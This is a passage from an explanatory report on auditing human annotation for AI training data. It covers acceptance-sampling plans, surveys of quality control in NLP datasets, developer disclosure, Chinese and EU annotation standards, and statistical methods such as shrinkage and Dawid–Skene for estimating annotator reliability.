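Klie and colleagues describe a search for the smallest plan that meets a developer's targets. Their "relaxed" example has an acceptable rate of 2%, an unacceptable rate of 5%, a producer's risk of 5% and a consumer's risk of 20%. For a batch of 1,000, the search goes as follows.

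The search starts with a limit of zero errors. A reviewer who read more than two items would reject too many acceptable batches, because even those contain 20 wrong labels, but would have to read at least 31 to stop enough unacceptable ones. No sample size satisfies both conditions, so the limit goes up to one error, then two, and so on. With a limit of five, the reviewer may read at most 140 items but must still read at least 153. With a limit of six, 175 items satisfy both conditions, so the smallest plan is to read 175 items and reject the batch if more than six are wrong.

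The published plans differ from the exact calculation. For a strict target, with rates of 1% and 3% and risks of 1% and 10%, Klie and colleagues give a sample of 428 and reject the batch if the sample has more than eight errors. That plan holds the consumer's risk to 5%, not the 10% they list. At 10%, the exact calculation gives a sample of 360 and a limit of seven errors.

For the relaxed target, they give a sample of 425 and a limit of eight. That sample size can't be right, because their own appendix gives only 278 for a batch of 3,380, and a smaller batch doesn't need a larger sample. Most likely two digits were swapped and the sample should be 245, which is the smallest that works with a limit of eight at a consumer's risk of 10%. The listed risk is 20%, so both published plans seem to use half the listed risk. At 20%, the exact answer is a sample of 175, while the binomial approximation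 gives 226 with a limit of eight. A team that copied the figure of 425 would read 250 more items than it had to, which is about 12 hours' work on comparisons.

Teams can avoid this by running the search themselves. Klie and colleagues published a Python package for it, and *AccSamplingDesign* describes an R package that covers the binomial case but not the exact calculation for small batches.

The chance that an accepted batch is bad depends on how many of the supplier's batches are bad, so it differs from the consumer's risk. The two are also easy to confuse, and Klie and colleagues make a similar mistake at one point. Suppose every batch has either 2% or 5% wrong labels, and the developer uses the plan with 175 items. If one batch in five is bad, about 5% of the accepted batches will be bad. If half are bad, about 17% of the accepted batches will be.

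### Reading in stages

A reviewer who finds ten errors in the first 60 items doesn't need to read another 115. Double sampling therefore splits the reading into two samples and skips the second if the first is decisive. In Klie and colleagues' relaxed version, the reviewer first reads 144 items, accepts the batch if at most three are wrong and rejects it if more than nine are. Otherwise the reviewer reads another 144 and rejects the batch if the two samples together contain more than nine errors. A batch with 2% errors passes after the first sample about two thirds of the time, so the reviewer reads around 190 items on average for such a batch.

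In sequential sampling, the reviewer decides after every item whether to accept the batch, reject it or continue. A running score compares how well the two error rates fit the results so far. For the relaxed target and a large batch, these rates are 2% and 5%, so each wrong label adds ln(0.05/0.02), or 0.916, and each correct one subtracts 0.031. The reviewer rejects the batch when the score reaches 2.77 and accepts it when the score falls to −1.56. These limits are calculated from the chosen risks of rejecting a good batch and accepting a bad one.

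The reviewer can accept the batch if the first 51 labels are all correct. Each wrong label postpones acceptance by about 30 items, and four wrong labels among the first 32 are enough to reject the batch. The reviewer needs only a random reading order and a table of limits.

Batches in the indifference zone can take a long time to judge, because their score can stay between the limits. The usual remedy is to stop at a fixed number of items and decide by the total. ISO's standard includes this cut-off in its plans. It estimates that, compared with a single sample, sequential sampling can save up to 85% of the reading for very good batches, and double sampling up to 37%. It also warns that inspectors misunderstand sequential rules more easily and that nobody can schedule the work in advance. Switching from one kind of plan to another halfway through a batch isn't allowed, because the results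 would then influence the choice of rule.

Klie and colleagues tried the plans on two datasets that earlier researchers had checked for errors. In CoNLL 2003, annotators marked names of people, places and organizations in 3,380 sentences, 6.42% of which contain a mistake. IMDB has 24,799 film reviews labelled positive or negative, with a known error rate of 2.01%. They simulated each audit 1,000 times, and the table gives the average number of items read. The last column shows the sample size needed for a confidence interval of plus or minus 1 percentage point (strict) or 2 points (relaxed). This size depends on the error rate the developer expects.

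| Dataset and target | Single sample | Double, with early stopping | Sequential, with cut-off | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003, strict | 585 | 361 | 92 | 803 to 1,389 |
| CoNLL 2003, relaxed | 278 | 185 | 98 | 288 to 443 |
| IMDB, strict | 682 | 683 | 462 | 992 to 1,993 |
| IMDB, relaxed | 305 | 348 | 155 | 260 to 501 |

The plans correctly rejected CoNLL 2003 almost every time, because its error rate is above both unacceptable levels. IMDB's error rate falls in the indifference zone under the strict target, and the decisions varied. Under the relaxed target, its error rate is almost exactly at the acceptable level, and most plans usually accepted it.

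Klie and colleagues conclude that acceptance sampling can cut the number of items to check by up to half compared with confidence intervals. In these simulations, sequential sampling often saves more than that, but a single sample may save nothing. In the relaxed IMDB case, the single-sample plan needs 305 items, more than the 260 for a confidence interval with an expected rate of 2%. The comparison is also a little unfair to confidence intervals, which give an estimate as well as a basis for a decision. A developer who stops after 92 items knows that the batch is bad but has only a rough idea how bad, which is awkward when negotiating with a labelling company.

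The IMDB error rate is probably too low. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (Chong, Hong and Manning, 2022) describes how an algorithm first flagged 1,310 suspicious reviews and people then checked only those, not the other 23,500 or so. The simulation still shows correctly how the plans behave at an error rate of 2%, but it doesn't show that IMDB should have passed.

### One careless annotator among twenty

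Klie and colleagues and ISO both list independent errors as an assumption. The hypergeometric formula doesn't need that assumption when the batch is fixed and the sample of items is truly random, so it holds even if one annotator made every mistake. Independence matters when the reviewer picks items in groups, or when the developer wants to assess the annotators as well as the batch.

Suppose the reviewer of the invented batch finds it convenient to read everything by two randomly chosen annotators, which is also 100 items. About 81% of the time, neither of the two hurried annotators will be among them, and the batch will look as if it had 5% errors. Survey statisticians describe the loss with a design effect:

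design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of items read per person, and ρ measures how much errors cluster within people, from 0 (no clustering) to 1. In the invented batch ρ is about 0.14, so with 50 items per person the design effect is about 8. The 100 items therefore give about as much information as 13 chosen at random. Klie and colleagues deal with a related problem by counting whole sentences or images as items, since several labels in the same sentence are often wrong together.

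A random sample can also miss a single bad annotator. Suppose one of the 20 gets 25 of 50 items wrong and the other 19 make no mistakes. A random sample of 50 items from the batch misses all 25 errors about 27% of the time. If the reviewer instead reads five items from every annotator, the chance of catching at least one error is about 97%.

But that takes twice as much reading, and most of the improvement comes from the extra items, since a random sample of 100 would catch at least one error 93% of the time. Reading the same number from everyone has a clearer advantage when the developer wants stronger evidence against a particular person, because it finds two or more of the bad annotator's errors 83% of the time, compared with 73% for the random 100.

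The developer needs a separate rule for such people, because the batch rule will not identify them. Only five of the 100 items come from the bad annotator, so the sample can contain at most five errors, and a rule that allows five will never reject this batch. Accepting it may be the right decision, since the overall error rate is 2.5%, but the developer would still want to know that one person's labels are little better than chance.

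A rule that excludes individual annotators on the basis of five items would regularly remove good ones. An annotator with a 5% error rate has only about a 2% chance of getting two or more wrong out of five, but on a project with 18 such annotators, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of them will. The hypothetical developer avoided this problem by having the reviewer read 20 more items from each suspected annotator.

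When annotators contribute different amounts but the developer reads the same number of items from each, the developer has to weight each person's error rate by their share of the batch to estimate the overall error rate. In the persuasion project, one person supplied more than a quarter of the annotations, so an unweighted average over the 18 annotators would have given that person's work far too little weight.

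### Reading suspect work first

Checking labels at random to find and fix errors wastes most of the effort on labels that are correct. Locu, which turned restaurant menus and other price lists into structured data, built TaskGrader to direct its reviewers. One price list could take a worker an hour or more, so paying several people to do each one was too expensive. Instead, experienced workers reviewed and corrected some of the lists.

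TaskGrader is a statistical model that predicts what share of a list's lines a reviewer would change. Its inputs include how long the worker took, the number of spelling mistakes, the time of day and the worker's past error scores. *Reducing Error in Context-Sensitive Crowdsourced Tasks* (Haas, Greenstein and colleagues, 2013) reported that TaskGrader caught 23% more errors than random checks for the same amount of reviewing.

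Two years later, *Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) tested a version of this approach on about 60,000 reviewed lists. Reviewers had changed less than 2.5% of the lines in 62% of the lists, so a lot of the reviewing was unnecessary. Targeting helps most when a team can review very little. With 20 reviews for every 100 lists, the system caught 118% more errors than random checking. With 40 reviews the gain was 54%, and with 100 it was 16%. These figures include the effect of a second improvement, sending some lists through review twice and others not at all.

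Features of the task, such as the time spent on it, predicted errors better than the worker's history did. The designers suggest this is because price lists vary a great deal in difficulty and because the company limited the hours of its weakest workers, so those who did most of the work were all fairly good. More than half had been there for at least two and a half years, and a designer's blog post, also titled *Argonaut* (2015), attributes the result to these long relationships. In a project that has just hired 500 strangers, the worker's history may well be the better predictor.

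But targeting biases the estimate of the error rate. In the invented audit, the reviewer first found nine errors in 100 items and then 16 more in 40 extra items from the two suspects. Together these give 25 errors in 140 items, or 18%, about twice the true rate. The developer can correct the estimate by calculating each group's error rate separately and weighting it by the group's number of labels. The two suspects got 20 of their 50 checked items wrong, or 40%, and the other 18 people got five of 90 wrong, or 5.6%. The weighted average is 9%, close to the true 8.5%.

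This repair works because the reviewer also read some items from people who were not under suspicion. Haas and colleagues reserved part of their reviewing capacity for the same purpose. If reviewers could check 30% of the lists, they used TaskGrader to choose 25% and picked the remaining 5% at random. They trained later versions of the model only on the random part, because training on lists chosen for their likely errors would have made it overestimate how common errors were.

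A random 5% is enough to retrain a model that processes thousands of lists a week, but it gives a poor estimate of the error rate in a single batch. In a batch of 1,000, it is only 50 items, and two errors in 50 are compatible with a rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 13%. Developers who also want a reliable estimate have to check more random items per batch, or combine the random items from several batches and accept that they will take longer to notice a decline in quality.

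Language models can also help reviewers choose which items to check. Chong and colleagues trained one on a dataset's labels, then ranked held-out items by how improbable the recorded label was under the model. Checking items in this order was far better at finding errors than earlier methods. But it worked less well for the kinds of mistakes people make than for labels the researchers had changed at random. Human errors tend to follow from something in the text, so a model trained on them partly learns to repeat them. If all 20 annotators habitually chose the longer response, a model trained on their choices would give those labels a high probability, but a reviewer who checked the facts in a random sample might notice the problem.

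### When reviewers make mistakes

All of these calculations treat the reviewer's verdict as correct. If a reviewer misses a share m of the wrong labels and wrongly faults a share f of the correct ones, the rate the reviewer reports will on average be

reported rate = true rate × (1 − m) + (1 − true rate) × f

Suppose the true error rate is 5%, and the reviewer misses 20% of the wrong labels and marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong. The reported error rate will be 8.75%, and more than half of the reported errors will be correct labels. Under the rule of at most five errors in 100, this batch would fail almost nine times in ten. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only measures the 8.75% more precisely.

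A developer who knows f and m can correct the distortion by solving the formula for the true rate. To find f and m, the developer needs someone else to recheck a random sample of the reviewer's verdicts, including labels the reviewer passed. Few teams seem likely to do this for every batch, but even one check would show whether the reviewer's mistakes are small compared with the error rate being measured.

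Verdicts can change substantially when a check is repeated. Chong and colleagues had crowd workers recheck 1,310 flagged IMDB reviews because they suspected that some workers in the original check had barely read the texts. In both checks, five people judged each review, and the label counted as wrong unless at least three of them agreed with it. With stricter controls on the workers, the verdict changed for 314 reviews (24%). For 249 of these, the label was judged wrong in the first check and right in the second. On 1,000 flagged Amazon product reviews, 43% of the verdicts changed. Flagged reviews are harder to judge than average, but the workers only had to decide whether each one was positive, negative or neutral.

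Experienced reviewers do better, though they also make some work worse. Haas and colleagues took 71 price lists in which the reviewer had changed more than 5% of the lines, and compared the versions before and after review without knowing which was which. The review had improved 51 lists and made seven worse, and they saw no clear difference in the other 13. TaskGrader counted every changed line as an error caught, so its reported gains include some changes that were useless or harmful.

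### Items with no agreed answer

A reviewer checking preference comparisons can also mark labels as wrong when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose either choice is defensible for 30% of the comparisons in a batch, and the reviewer and the annotator each pick the one they like. If they differ on half of these, the reviewer will report an error rate of 15% even if the annotator made no real errors. A confidence interval around that figure would describe how often two people's tastes differ, rather than how often the annotator makes mistakes.

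A realistic rate of agreement comes from the 2023 project that used written feedback to train a summarizer of Reddit posts. In a small test on ten posts, 17 annotators hired through Surge AI agreed with the researchers' choices 81% of the time. At that rate, researchers who audited a batch against their own choices would mark about 19% of the labels as wrong, and the invented developer's rule would reject almost every such batch. ISO recommends its plans for single batches only when the expected error rate is well below 10%, which rules out this kind of audit on most preference data.

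Haas and colleagues met the same difficulty when they paid workers to choose colours for business websites, where several palettes might suit a company. They said the quality of such work was especially hard to judge, and ran their experiments on price lists instead.

A developer can narrow the definition of an error to something people can agree on. In the paracetamol example, the reviewer would mark a label as wrong if the annotator had preferred the dangerous dose, because the instructions put accuracy first. If both responses were accurate and differed only in tone, the reviewer would count either choice as correct. The sampling formulas then apply again, with an error rate that is lower and more narrowly defined.

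This choice matters even in IMDB, where the question is fairly simple. In Chong and colleagues' second check, 541 of the flagged labels counted as wrong, but for 358 of these, no three of the five readers agreed on a replacement. If only the other 183 count as errors, the known error rate in the 25,000 reviews falls from 2.2% to 0.7%. The lower figure is within the strict target's acceptable rate of 1%, but the higher one is in the indifference zone, where the same dataset might pass one audit and fail the next.

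## Surveys of published datasets and written standards for annotation checks

A developer can calculate how many labels to check to get a reliable error rate, but published projects rarely seem to do so. The best evidence is *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, for which Klie and colleagues read 591 papers introducing text datasets and recorded the quality controls each reported.

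The survey drew its papers from Papers With Code, a website where volunteers listed machine-learning datasets, and included only those from the main conferences and journals in natural language processing (NLP). In 277 of the papers, the labels came from existing websites or automatic methods, with no human annotation. Another 16 used people only to check automatic labels. In the remaining 298, people labelled or wrote the data. The table gives the share of these 298 papers that reported each control.

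| Control | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring agreement between annotators | 156 | 52% |
| Validating finished work in a separate step | 125 | 41% |
| Filtering candidates by past work, such as approval rate | 80 | 26% |
| Correcting poor items | 68 | 22% |
| Running a pilot study | 67 | 22% |
| Giving a qualification test | 56 | 18% |
| Training annotators | 55 | 18% |
| Estimating an error rate | 54 | 18% |
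| Removing annotators | 39 | 13% |
| Using gold questions | 28 | 9% |

Only 39 papers mentioned removing annotators, so at most 13% described the full loop of choosing annotators, auditing their work, excluding some and having items redone. Papers reported remedies less often than measurements. Klie and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the share of papers that reported any remedy, with 41% in their text and an implied 55% in their table.

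Klie and colleagues also gave each paper an overall grade. About 25% were excellent, 45% sufficient and 30% subpar. Subpar papers reported no agreement, validation, inspection or similar control. The first author did all the coding, going through the papers several times over more than 100 hours, so agreement between coders can't be calculated. The line between "excellent" and "sufficient" is therefore fairly subjective, as they acknowledge, but it's easier to tell whether a paper mentions any control at all.

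The sample probably makes the field's quality control look better than it is, because Papers With Code favoured popular and recent datasets and every paper had passed peer review at a leading venue. But some teams must have trained or tested their annotators without mentioning it, so the table may understate how common some of these controls are.

### Reported error rates

Among the 18% of papers that estimated an error rate, the mean rate was 8.27% and the median 6%. These figures can't be taken as the error rate of a typical dataset, because they come only from teams that looked for mistakes and were willing to publish what they found. Teams that found many errors may have corrected them first or left the figure out, and the definition of an error varies by task.

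Most of the error rates came from samples, with a median size of 200 items. Twelve errors in 200 items would give the median rate of 6%, but that result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 10%. Klie and colleagues found no paper that justified its sample size statistically. Teams usually picked a round number such as 100 or 200, or a percentage such as 5%. The survey recommends reading at least 500 items, or the whole dataset if it is smaller, and publishing a confidence interval with the rate.

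Around half the papers gave an agreement value with no interpretation, and some called values below 0.3 reasonable. Most of the Krippendorff's alphas were below 0.667, the minimum Krippendorff set for tentative conclusions. If a paper gives only the number, readers can't tell whether a low value reflects poor work or a subjective question.

### Two error rates for one dataset

Klie and colleagues illustrate the danger of small samples with TACRED, a dataset for relation extraction, in which an annotator reads a sentence that mentions two people, places or organizations and chooses the relation between them, such as "employee of". Crowd workers validated a quarter of TACRED's annotations during its construction. Its creators then inspected 300 items and estimated an error rate of about 6.7%. Other researchers later inspected the whole dataset and found an error rate of 23.9%.

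But the small sample can't explain this difference. If 23.9% of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 wrong labels on average and almost never fewer than 50. The creators' estimate implies they found about 20. Reading 500 items, as the survey recommends, would have made their estimate more precise but about as low.

The 300 items may not have been a random sample, or the two groups may have judged the labels differently. If the later researchers' figure is correct and the sample was random, the creators missed about 72% of the wrong labels. If the creators' figure is correct, the later researchers marked about 18% of the correct labels as wrong. The true error rate could also lie between the two figures.

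Differing definitions of an error could explain much of the gap. Suppose a sentence says that a woman runs a company's Lisbon office, and an annotator labels the relation between her and Lisbon "lives in". One reviewer might accept this as a likely inference, while another might mark it wrong because the sentence only gives her workplace. For ambiguous items, Klie and colleagues advise reviewers to ask whether the label makes sense at all, which is a lenient test. A team that relabels every item and counts each difference as an error will report a higher error rate for the same data.

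Klie and colleagues don't report which definition either group used, so it is unclear whether the creators were careless or the later researchers were stricter. Another group estimated the rate at around 50%, but from a smaller, unrepresentative sample. An error rate is hard to interpret unless the team also publishes how it chose the items and what it told reviewers to count as wrong.

### Reporting since 2018

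A newer and larger survey, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that these gaps in reporting have persisted. It covers 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The survey counts each task separately because one paper may use trained experts to build a dataset and crowd workers to evaluate a model.

Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of the tasks and how many items people annotated for 86% of them. They reported annotator training for only 18.7% of the tasks, close to the 18% of papers that reported it in the earlier survey. The two surveys selected papers in different ways, so the low figure for training is probably not due to how either one selected papers.

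In the newer survey, Kunilovskaya and colleagues found a rate of 34.1% for annotation guidelines, whereas Klie and colleagues found that 60% of papers had described their labelling scheme, shown the interface or published guidelines in some form. Reporting hasn't necessarily become worse, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues counted guidelines only if another team could realistically use them to repeat the work, and a screenshot of the interface wouldn't normally be enough.

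The survey used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to extract all this information. To test the model, 12 researchers coded 41 papers by hand and then settled their disagreements. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement, was 0.606 between the model and the settled answers, and 0.585 among the researchers before they settled their disagreements. Both values are below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions. The researchers agreed well on explicit facts such as pay, but less well on recruitment, guidelines and quality control, often because the papers were vague. The survey is therefore more useful for broad patterns than for exact percentages.

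One such pattern concerns a checklist that the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the main NLP conferences, introduced in 2022. It asks authors about their data, annotation and ethical issues. Kunilovskaya and colleagues calculated what share of the relevant details each task reported and compared the trend before and after the checklist. Reporting improved steadily from 2018 to 2021 and more slowly after 2022, with no substantial jump when the checklist appeared. The checklist may have formalized habits that were already spreading. The survey had no comparable group of conferences without a checklist, so it can't show how reporting would have changed without one.

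Papers that built datasets reported more about their annotators than papers that used people to evaluate models. Kunilovskaya and colleagues also stress that a team may have used a control without reporting it. In the survey, a team that trained its annotators for a week but didn't report it looks the same as one that gave them no training.

### What model developers disclose

Reviewers can ask academic authors for missing details, but companies choose what to publish about their models, and most have disclosed less over time. *Decoding Alignment* covers the public documents for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It grades, from 0 to 4, how deeply the documents for each release answer ten questions, including how the company hired, selected and prepared annotators. It finds high-quality information only for early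 versions of GPT, Claude and Llama.

The early documents describe quite different policies. For a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the labelling company Scale AI. It screened them partly by how often they agreed with its own researchers when flagging sensitive content and ranking responses. For its 2022 project, Anthropic mainly hired experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk and kept the most prolific ones. It didn't filter them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality, and hoped to benefit from a variety of opinions. Keeping the most prolific workers may help explain why so few people produced most of its published comparisons.

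Anthropic left out comparisons in which the annotator had expressed only the weakest preference, which probably removed many close calls. OpenAI screened annotators and favoured those who shared its researchers' judgment. Neither company reported how the other's policy would have affected its models.

OpenAI published nothing further about choosing annotators for GPT-4 and later models. Anthropic states in its documents for Claude 3 and Claude 4 that outside platforms engage and manage the workers. Google referred to its best practices for Gemini but did not describe any training or screening. The documents for Gemma and Qwen do not cover hiring or preparing annotators.

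*Decoding Alignment* suggests that companies may omit information about human feedback because they are now more interested in new capabilities, have nothing new to report about it, or rely more on AI-generated data. Secrecy is another possible reason, and it fits Lambert's observation that leading laboratories treat human comparisons as a competitive advantage. The grades are one person's judgment, but any reader would find the same information missing.

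*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual series, measures disclosure more broadly, giving companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. The 13 companies it scored averaged just under 41, down from an average of 58 in 2024. Part of this drop may come from changes to the index, since more than half of the indicators were new, some of the older ones were stricter, and the group of companies had changed.

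Three indicators concern data that people create for a model. A company earns these points by disclosing its main sources of such data, its instructions for creating it, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections. None of the three covers how a company tests annotators or checks batches, so a company could earn all three points without publishing a pass mark or a redo rate.

These indicators belong to a group of 34 on the resources used to build a model, which also covers other data and computing power. IBM earned every point in this group. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so neither can have satisfied any of the indicators on human-made data. The previous edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2025), also lists data labour among the areas where most or all developers remained opaque. Some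 of what companies disclosed that year was only that they used no human labour to create training data.

### Written rules for annotation checks

Governments and standards bodies have begun to specify how developers should manage annotation, mostly in general terms. Article 10 of the EU's AI Act is binding, but it applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not to language models in general. It requires appropriate data governance for annotation and labelling, and datasets that are free of errors "to the best extent possible", but it has no rule for sampling batches. ISO/IEC 5259-4, a voluntary international standard, gives guidance on managing data quality for machine learning, including labelling.

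China's interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, are binding. They require developers who use annotation to write clear rules for it, assess its quality, check a sample of the labels for accuracy and give annotators the necessary training.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) turns these duties into a procedure. The final text, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025. "GB/T" marks a national standard as recommended rather than mandatory. That status may matter less in practice, because the standard is meant to support the registration and evaluation of AI services that could influence public opinion. But its translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that the stricter parts can be enforced in such a competitive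 industry.

The standard requires annotators to complete training and pass an assessment before they start. The assessment covers the relevant laws, the annotation rules, the software, data security and the ability to recognize safety risks. Developers must retrain and reassess annotators periodically and be able to suspend or withdraw their permission to work. The same person may not both annotate and review the data for a task.

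The checks depend on the purpose of the data. For data that teaches a model to perform tasks, the developer must have people read a sample of every batch. The developer must have the batch annotated again if they find inaccurate content, and must discard the batch if they find illegal or "unhealthy" content. For data that teaches a model to respond safely, at least one reviewer must approve every item.

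The clause on sampling sets neither a sample size nor a maximum number of errors. Read literally, it requires the whole batch to be sent back if the sample contains a single inaccurate label. This rule is stricter when reviewers check more labels. If 50 of a batch's 1,000 labels are wrong, a reviewer who checks 100 at random has less than a 1% chance of finding no errors, but one who checks ten has about a 60% chance. Developers who can choose the sample size can therefore improve a batch's chance of passing by checking fewer labels. An acceptance-sampling plan prevents this by fixing both the sample size and the number of errors allowed.

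Redoing the whole batch is also wasteful when most of it is correct. In the invented batch, the developer paid $60 to have 100 comparisons redone, whereas redoing all 1,000 would have cost $600. The standard doesn't specify whether the original annotators or replacements should redo the work.

A companion standard on annotation, GB/T 45674-2025, is also recommended and took effect on the same day. CSET had found no public copy of the full final text by October 2025, so the requirements below come from an April 2024 draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), and may have changed.

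The draft divides the work among annotators, reviewers, arbitrators who settle disagreements, and supervisors who make spot checks. Nobody may hold two of these roles in the same task. Reviewers send substandard work back and check the corrected version. For safety data, the developer must discard a batch if more than 5% of the items break the rules.

At least one reviewer must approve each safety item, so this percentage is subject to reviewers' mistakes but not to sampling error. Safety items must make up at least 30% of the annotations used for fine-tuning (further training on examples of good responses), so a set of 1,000 annotations requires reviewing at least 300 items.

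CSET notes that the draft defines "safety" broadly, to include censoring criticism of Communist Party rule and unflattering portrayals of China. The checks that remove dangerous advice therefore also remove such political views, and an annotator who lets one through has made an error under the rules.

The draft's most useful requirement for measuring quality may be its correction log. For every correction, the developer must record who made the original annotation, who changed it, when each person did the work, and both versions of the content. A developer could use this log to measure how much redoing annotations improves the data. Few academic projects publish a similar log.

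The draft also describes how to test whether a developer follows the rules. Inspectors would look at the training and review records, question randomly chosen annotators and reread a random sample of the data. Alibaba's cloud business and DeepSeek both helped write the Standardization Administration of China's basic requirements, but *Decoding Alignment* found nothing in Alibaba's documents about how it chose Qwen's annotators. Neither fact shows whether Alibaba follows the rules, but published inspection results could.

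## Estimating an annotator's reliability from past work

Entry tests, audits and correction logs record how many of an annotator's items were checked and how many of those were right. Developers want to use this record to estimate how often the annotator will be right in the future. The share of checked items that were right can be a poor estimate, most often because few items were checked.

### Passing a short test

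On a ten-question qualification test with a pass mark of eight, a candidate who is right 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing (23% for exactly eight right, 12% for nine and 3% for all ten). A candidate who is right 90% of the time has a 93% chance of passing.

How useful this check is depends on who applies. If half the applicants are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%, then 71% of those who pass will come from the better group. If only one applicant in five is in the better group, that share falls to 38%.

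A pass mark of nine would keep out more of the weaker candidates but also fail more of the better ones. A longer test would pass fewer of the weaker candidates and fail fewer of the better ones. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 32, the weaker candidate passes 11% of the time and the better one 98%. But at three minutes a question, the test takes two hours instead of 30 minutes, and a developer who pays candidates $12 an hour spends $24 on each one instead of $6. Retakes make a test easier to pass by luck. If the weaker candidate takes two different ten-question tests, they will pass at least one 62% of the time.

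### Why top scorers do worse later

Suppose 100 candidates take the ten-question test, and their true accuracies average 80%, with a standard deviation of about nine percentage points. Around 16 of them will get full marks. On a second test of the same difficulty, those 16 will average about 8.7. Some of them were very good, but the average drops because others were only fairly good and had luck on the first test that they can't expect to repeat, not because anyone became careless.

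Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it affects low scorers too. Candidates who got five right will average about seven next time. A developer who retrained them in between could easily credit the training with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The remedy is to shrink each score toward the group average:

estimate = (n × score + k × average) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of items checked, and k acts like a number of extra, imaginary items on which the person scored the group average. In the example k is 20, so ten right answers out of ten give an estimate of 87%, and five out of ten give 70%. With 200 checked items, the person's own score has 91% of the weight in the estimate, so shrinkage has little effect.

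The right value of k depends on how much people really differ:

k = average × (1 − average) / variance − 1

The variance here is the variance of the true accuracies, which the developer can't observe. The developer can estimate it by calculating the variance of the test scores and subtracting the part that luck would produce, which is roughly average × (1 − average) / n. In the example, luck accounts for two thirds of the variance in the scores. If luck accounted for all of the variance, the best estimate for every candidate would be the group average.

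The developer also has to choose which group's average to shrink each annotator's estimate toward. Using the average for the annotator's country or recruitment channel may predict reliability better, but it lowers some annotators' estimates because of other people's work.

*Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025), a dataset of clinicians' judgments about mental healthcare, applies a similar idea to the labels themselves. Its model estimates separate parameters for each clinician from all of that clinician's answers. This smooths the labels for questions with few answers while keeping some of the differences between clinicians.

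### Inferring answers and error rates together

Scoring annotators on a test requires known answers. In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate annotators' quality without known answers when several people label the same items. *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (Vaughan, 2018), a survey of crowdsourcing research, describes how the method works. It starts by taking the majority vote on each item as the truth. It then estimates each annotator's quality from how well they match those answers, uses these estimates to work out the most likely answers again, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

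In this invented table, five annotators have each labelled the same eight items A or B.

| Item | P | Q | R | S | T | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A | A | A |
| 2 | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| 3 | A | A | A | A | B | A |
| 4 | A | A | B | B | A | A |
| 5 | B | B | B | B | B | B |
| 6 | B | B | A | B | A | B |
| 7 | A | A | A | B | B | A |
| 8 | B | B | A | A | A | A |

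P and Q match the majority on seven items, and R, S and T each match it on five. With so few items, it makes sense to shrink the scores, here by adding one imaginary right answer and one wrong one to each record. That gives P and Q an accuracy of 80% and the other three 60%.

If the true answer to item 8 is B, the probability of these five labels is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.041. If it is A, the probability is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.0086. If A and B were equally likely beforehand, B now has a probability of 83%, even though three of the five annotators chose A. The same calculation leaves the other seven answers unchanged.

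With item 8 changed to B, P and Q match all eight answers, and R, S and T match four each. The estimated accuracy is now 90% for P and Q and 50% for the other three. An annotator with 50% accuracy does no better than chance, so R, S and T no longer have any influence, and the probability of B on item 8 rises to 99%. No answer changes after that, so the loop stops.

P and Q gave identical labels throughout the table. They could be two careful people, two friends sharing answers, or one person with two accounts. The calculation multiplies their probabilities, which is correct only if annotators make their mistakes independently. If Q copied from P, item 8 has one vote for B against three for A, and the majority may have been right.

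Dawid and Skene's original model gives each annotator a confusion matrix instead of a single accuracy. The matrix is a table of the probabilities that the annotator gives each possible label for each true answer. This matters when mistakes go mostly one way, as with someone who often marks acceptable responses as unacceptable but rarely does the reverse. The model can also use the answers of an annotator who always swaps the two labels, since reversing those answers makes them correct.

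The basic model also treats all items as equally hard. Vaughan's survey lists many extensions that let difficulty vary between items or skills vary between workers. It also cites a comparison of 17 such algorithms, in which different ones did best on different datasets and the 1979 version performed fairly well.

None of them can do much with the invented batch of 1,000 comparisons, where each item has a single label.

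Chen, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Active Learning with Crowd Sourcing Improves Information Retrieval*, used Dawid–Skene scores to decide whom to pay. Workers on Mechanical Turk read a search query and four passages, then picked the passage that answered it best or said that none did. Three workers judged each query. One of the four passages was selected at random, so workers who often chose it were probably guessing. Workers with low scores did choose it more often, but this is partly because the scores depend on agreement between workers, and someone who picks the random passage will usually disagree with the other two.

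The researchers shrank the scores of workers who had done little work, and blocked and refused to pay anyone whose score was below 0.15. The share of labels they rejected ranged from 0% in one round to 27% in the first. They attributed the 27% to reminders missing from their instructions, and made amends with the workers who complained. Low scores in that round showed that workers disagreed with their colleagues, but the researchers' mistake was at least partly the cause.

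### The same idea for comparisons

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, adapted the approach to comparisons. They started from the formula that links reward-model scores to choices, which statisticians call the Bradley–Terry model, and added one number for each annotator. Their method, CrowdBT, uses

P(annotator k prefers i to j) = η_k × σ(s_i − s_j) + (1 − η_k) × σ(s_j − s_i)

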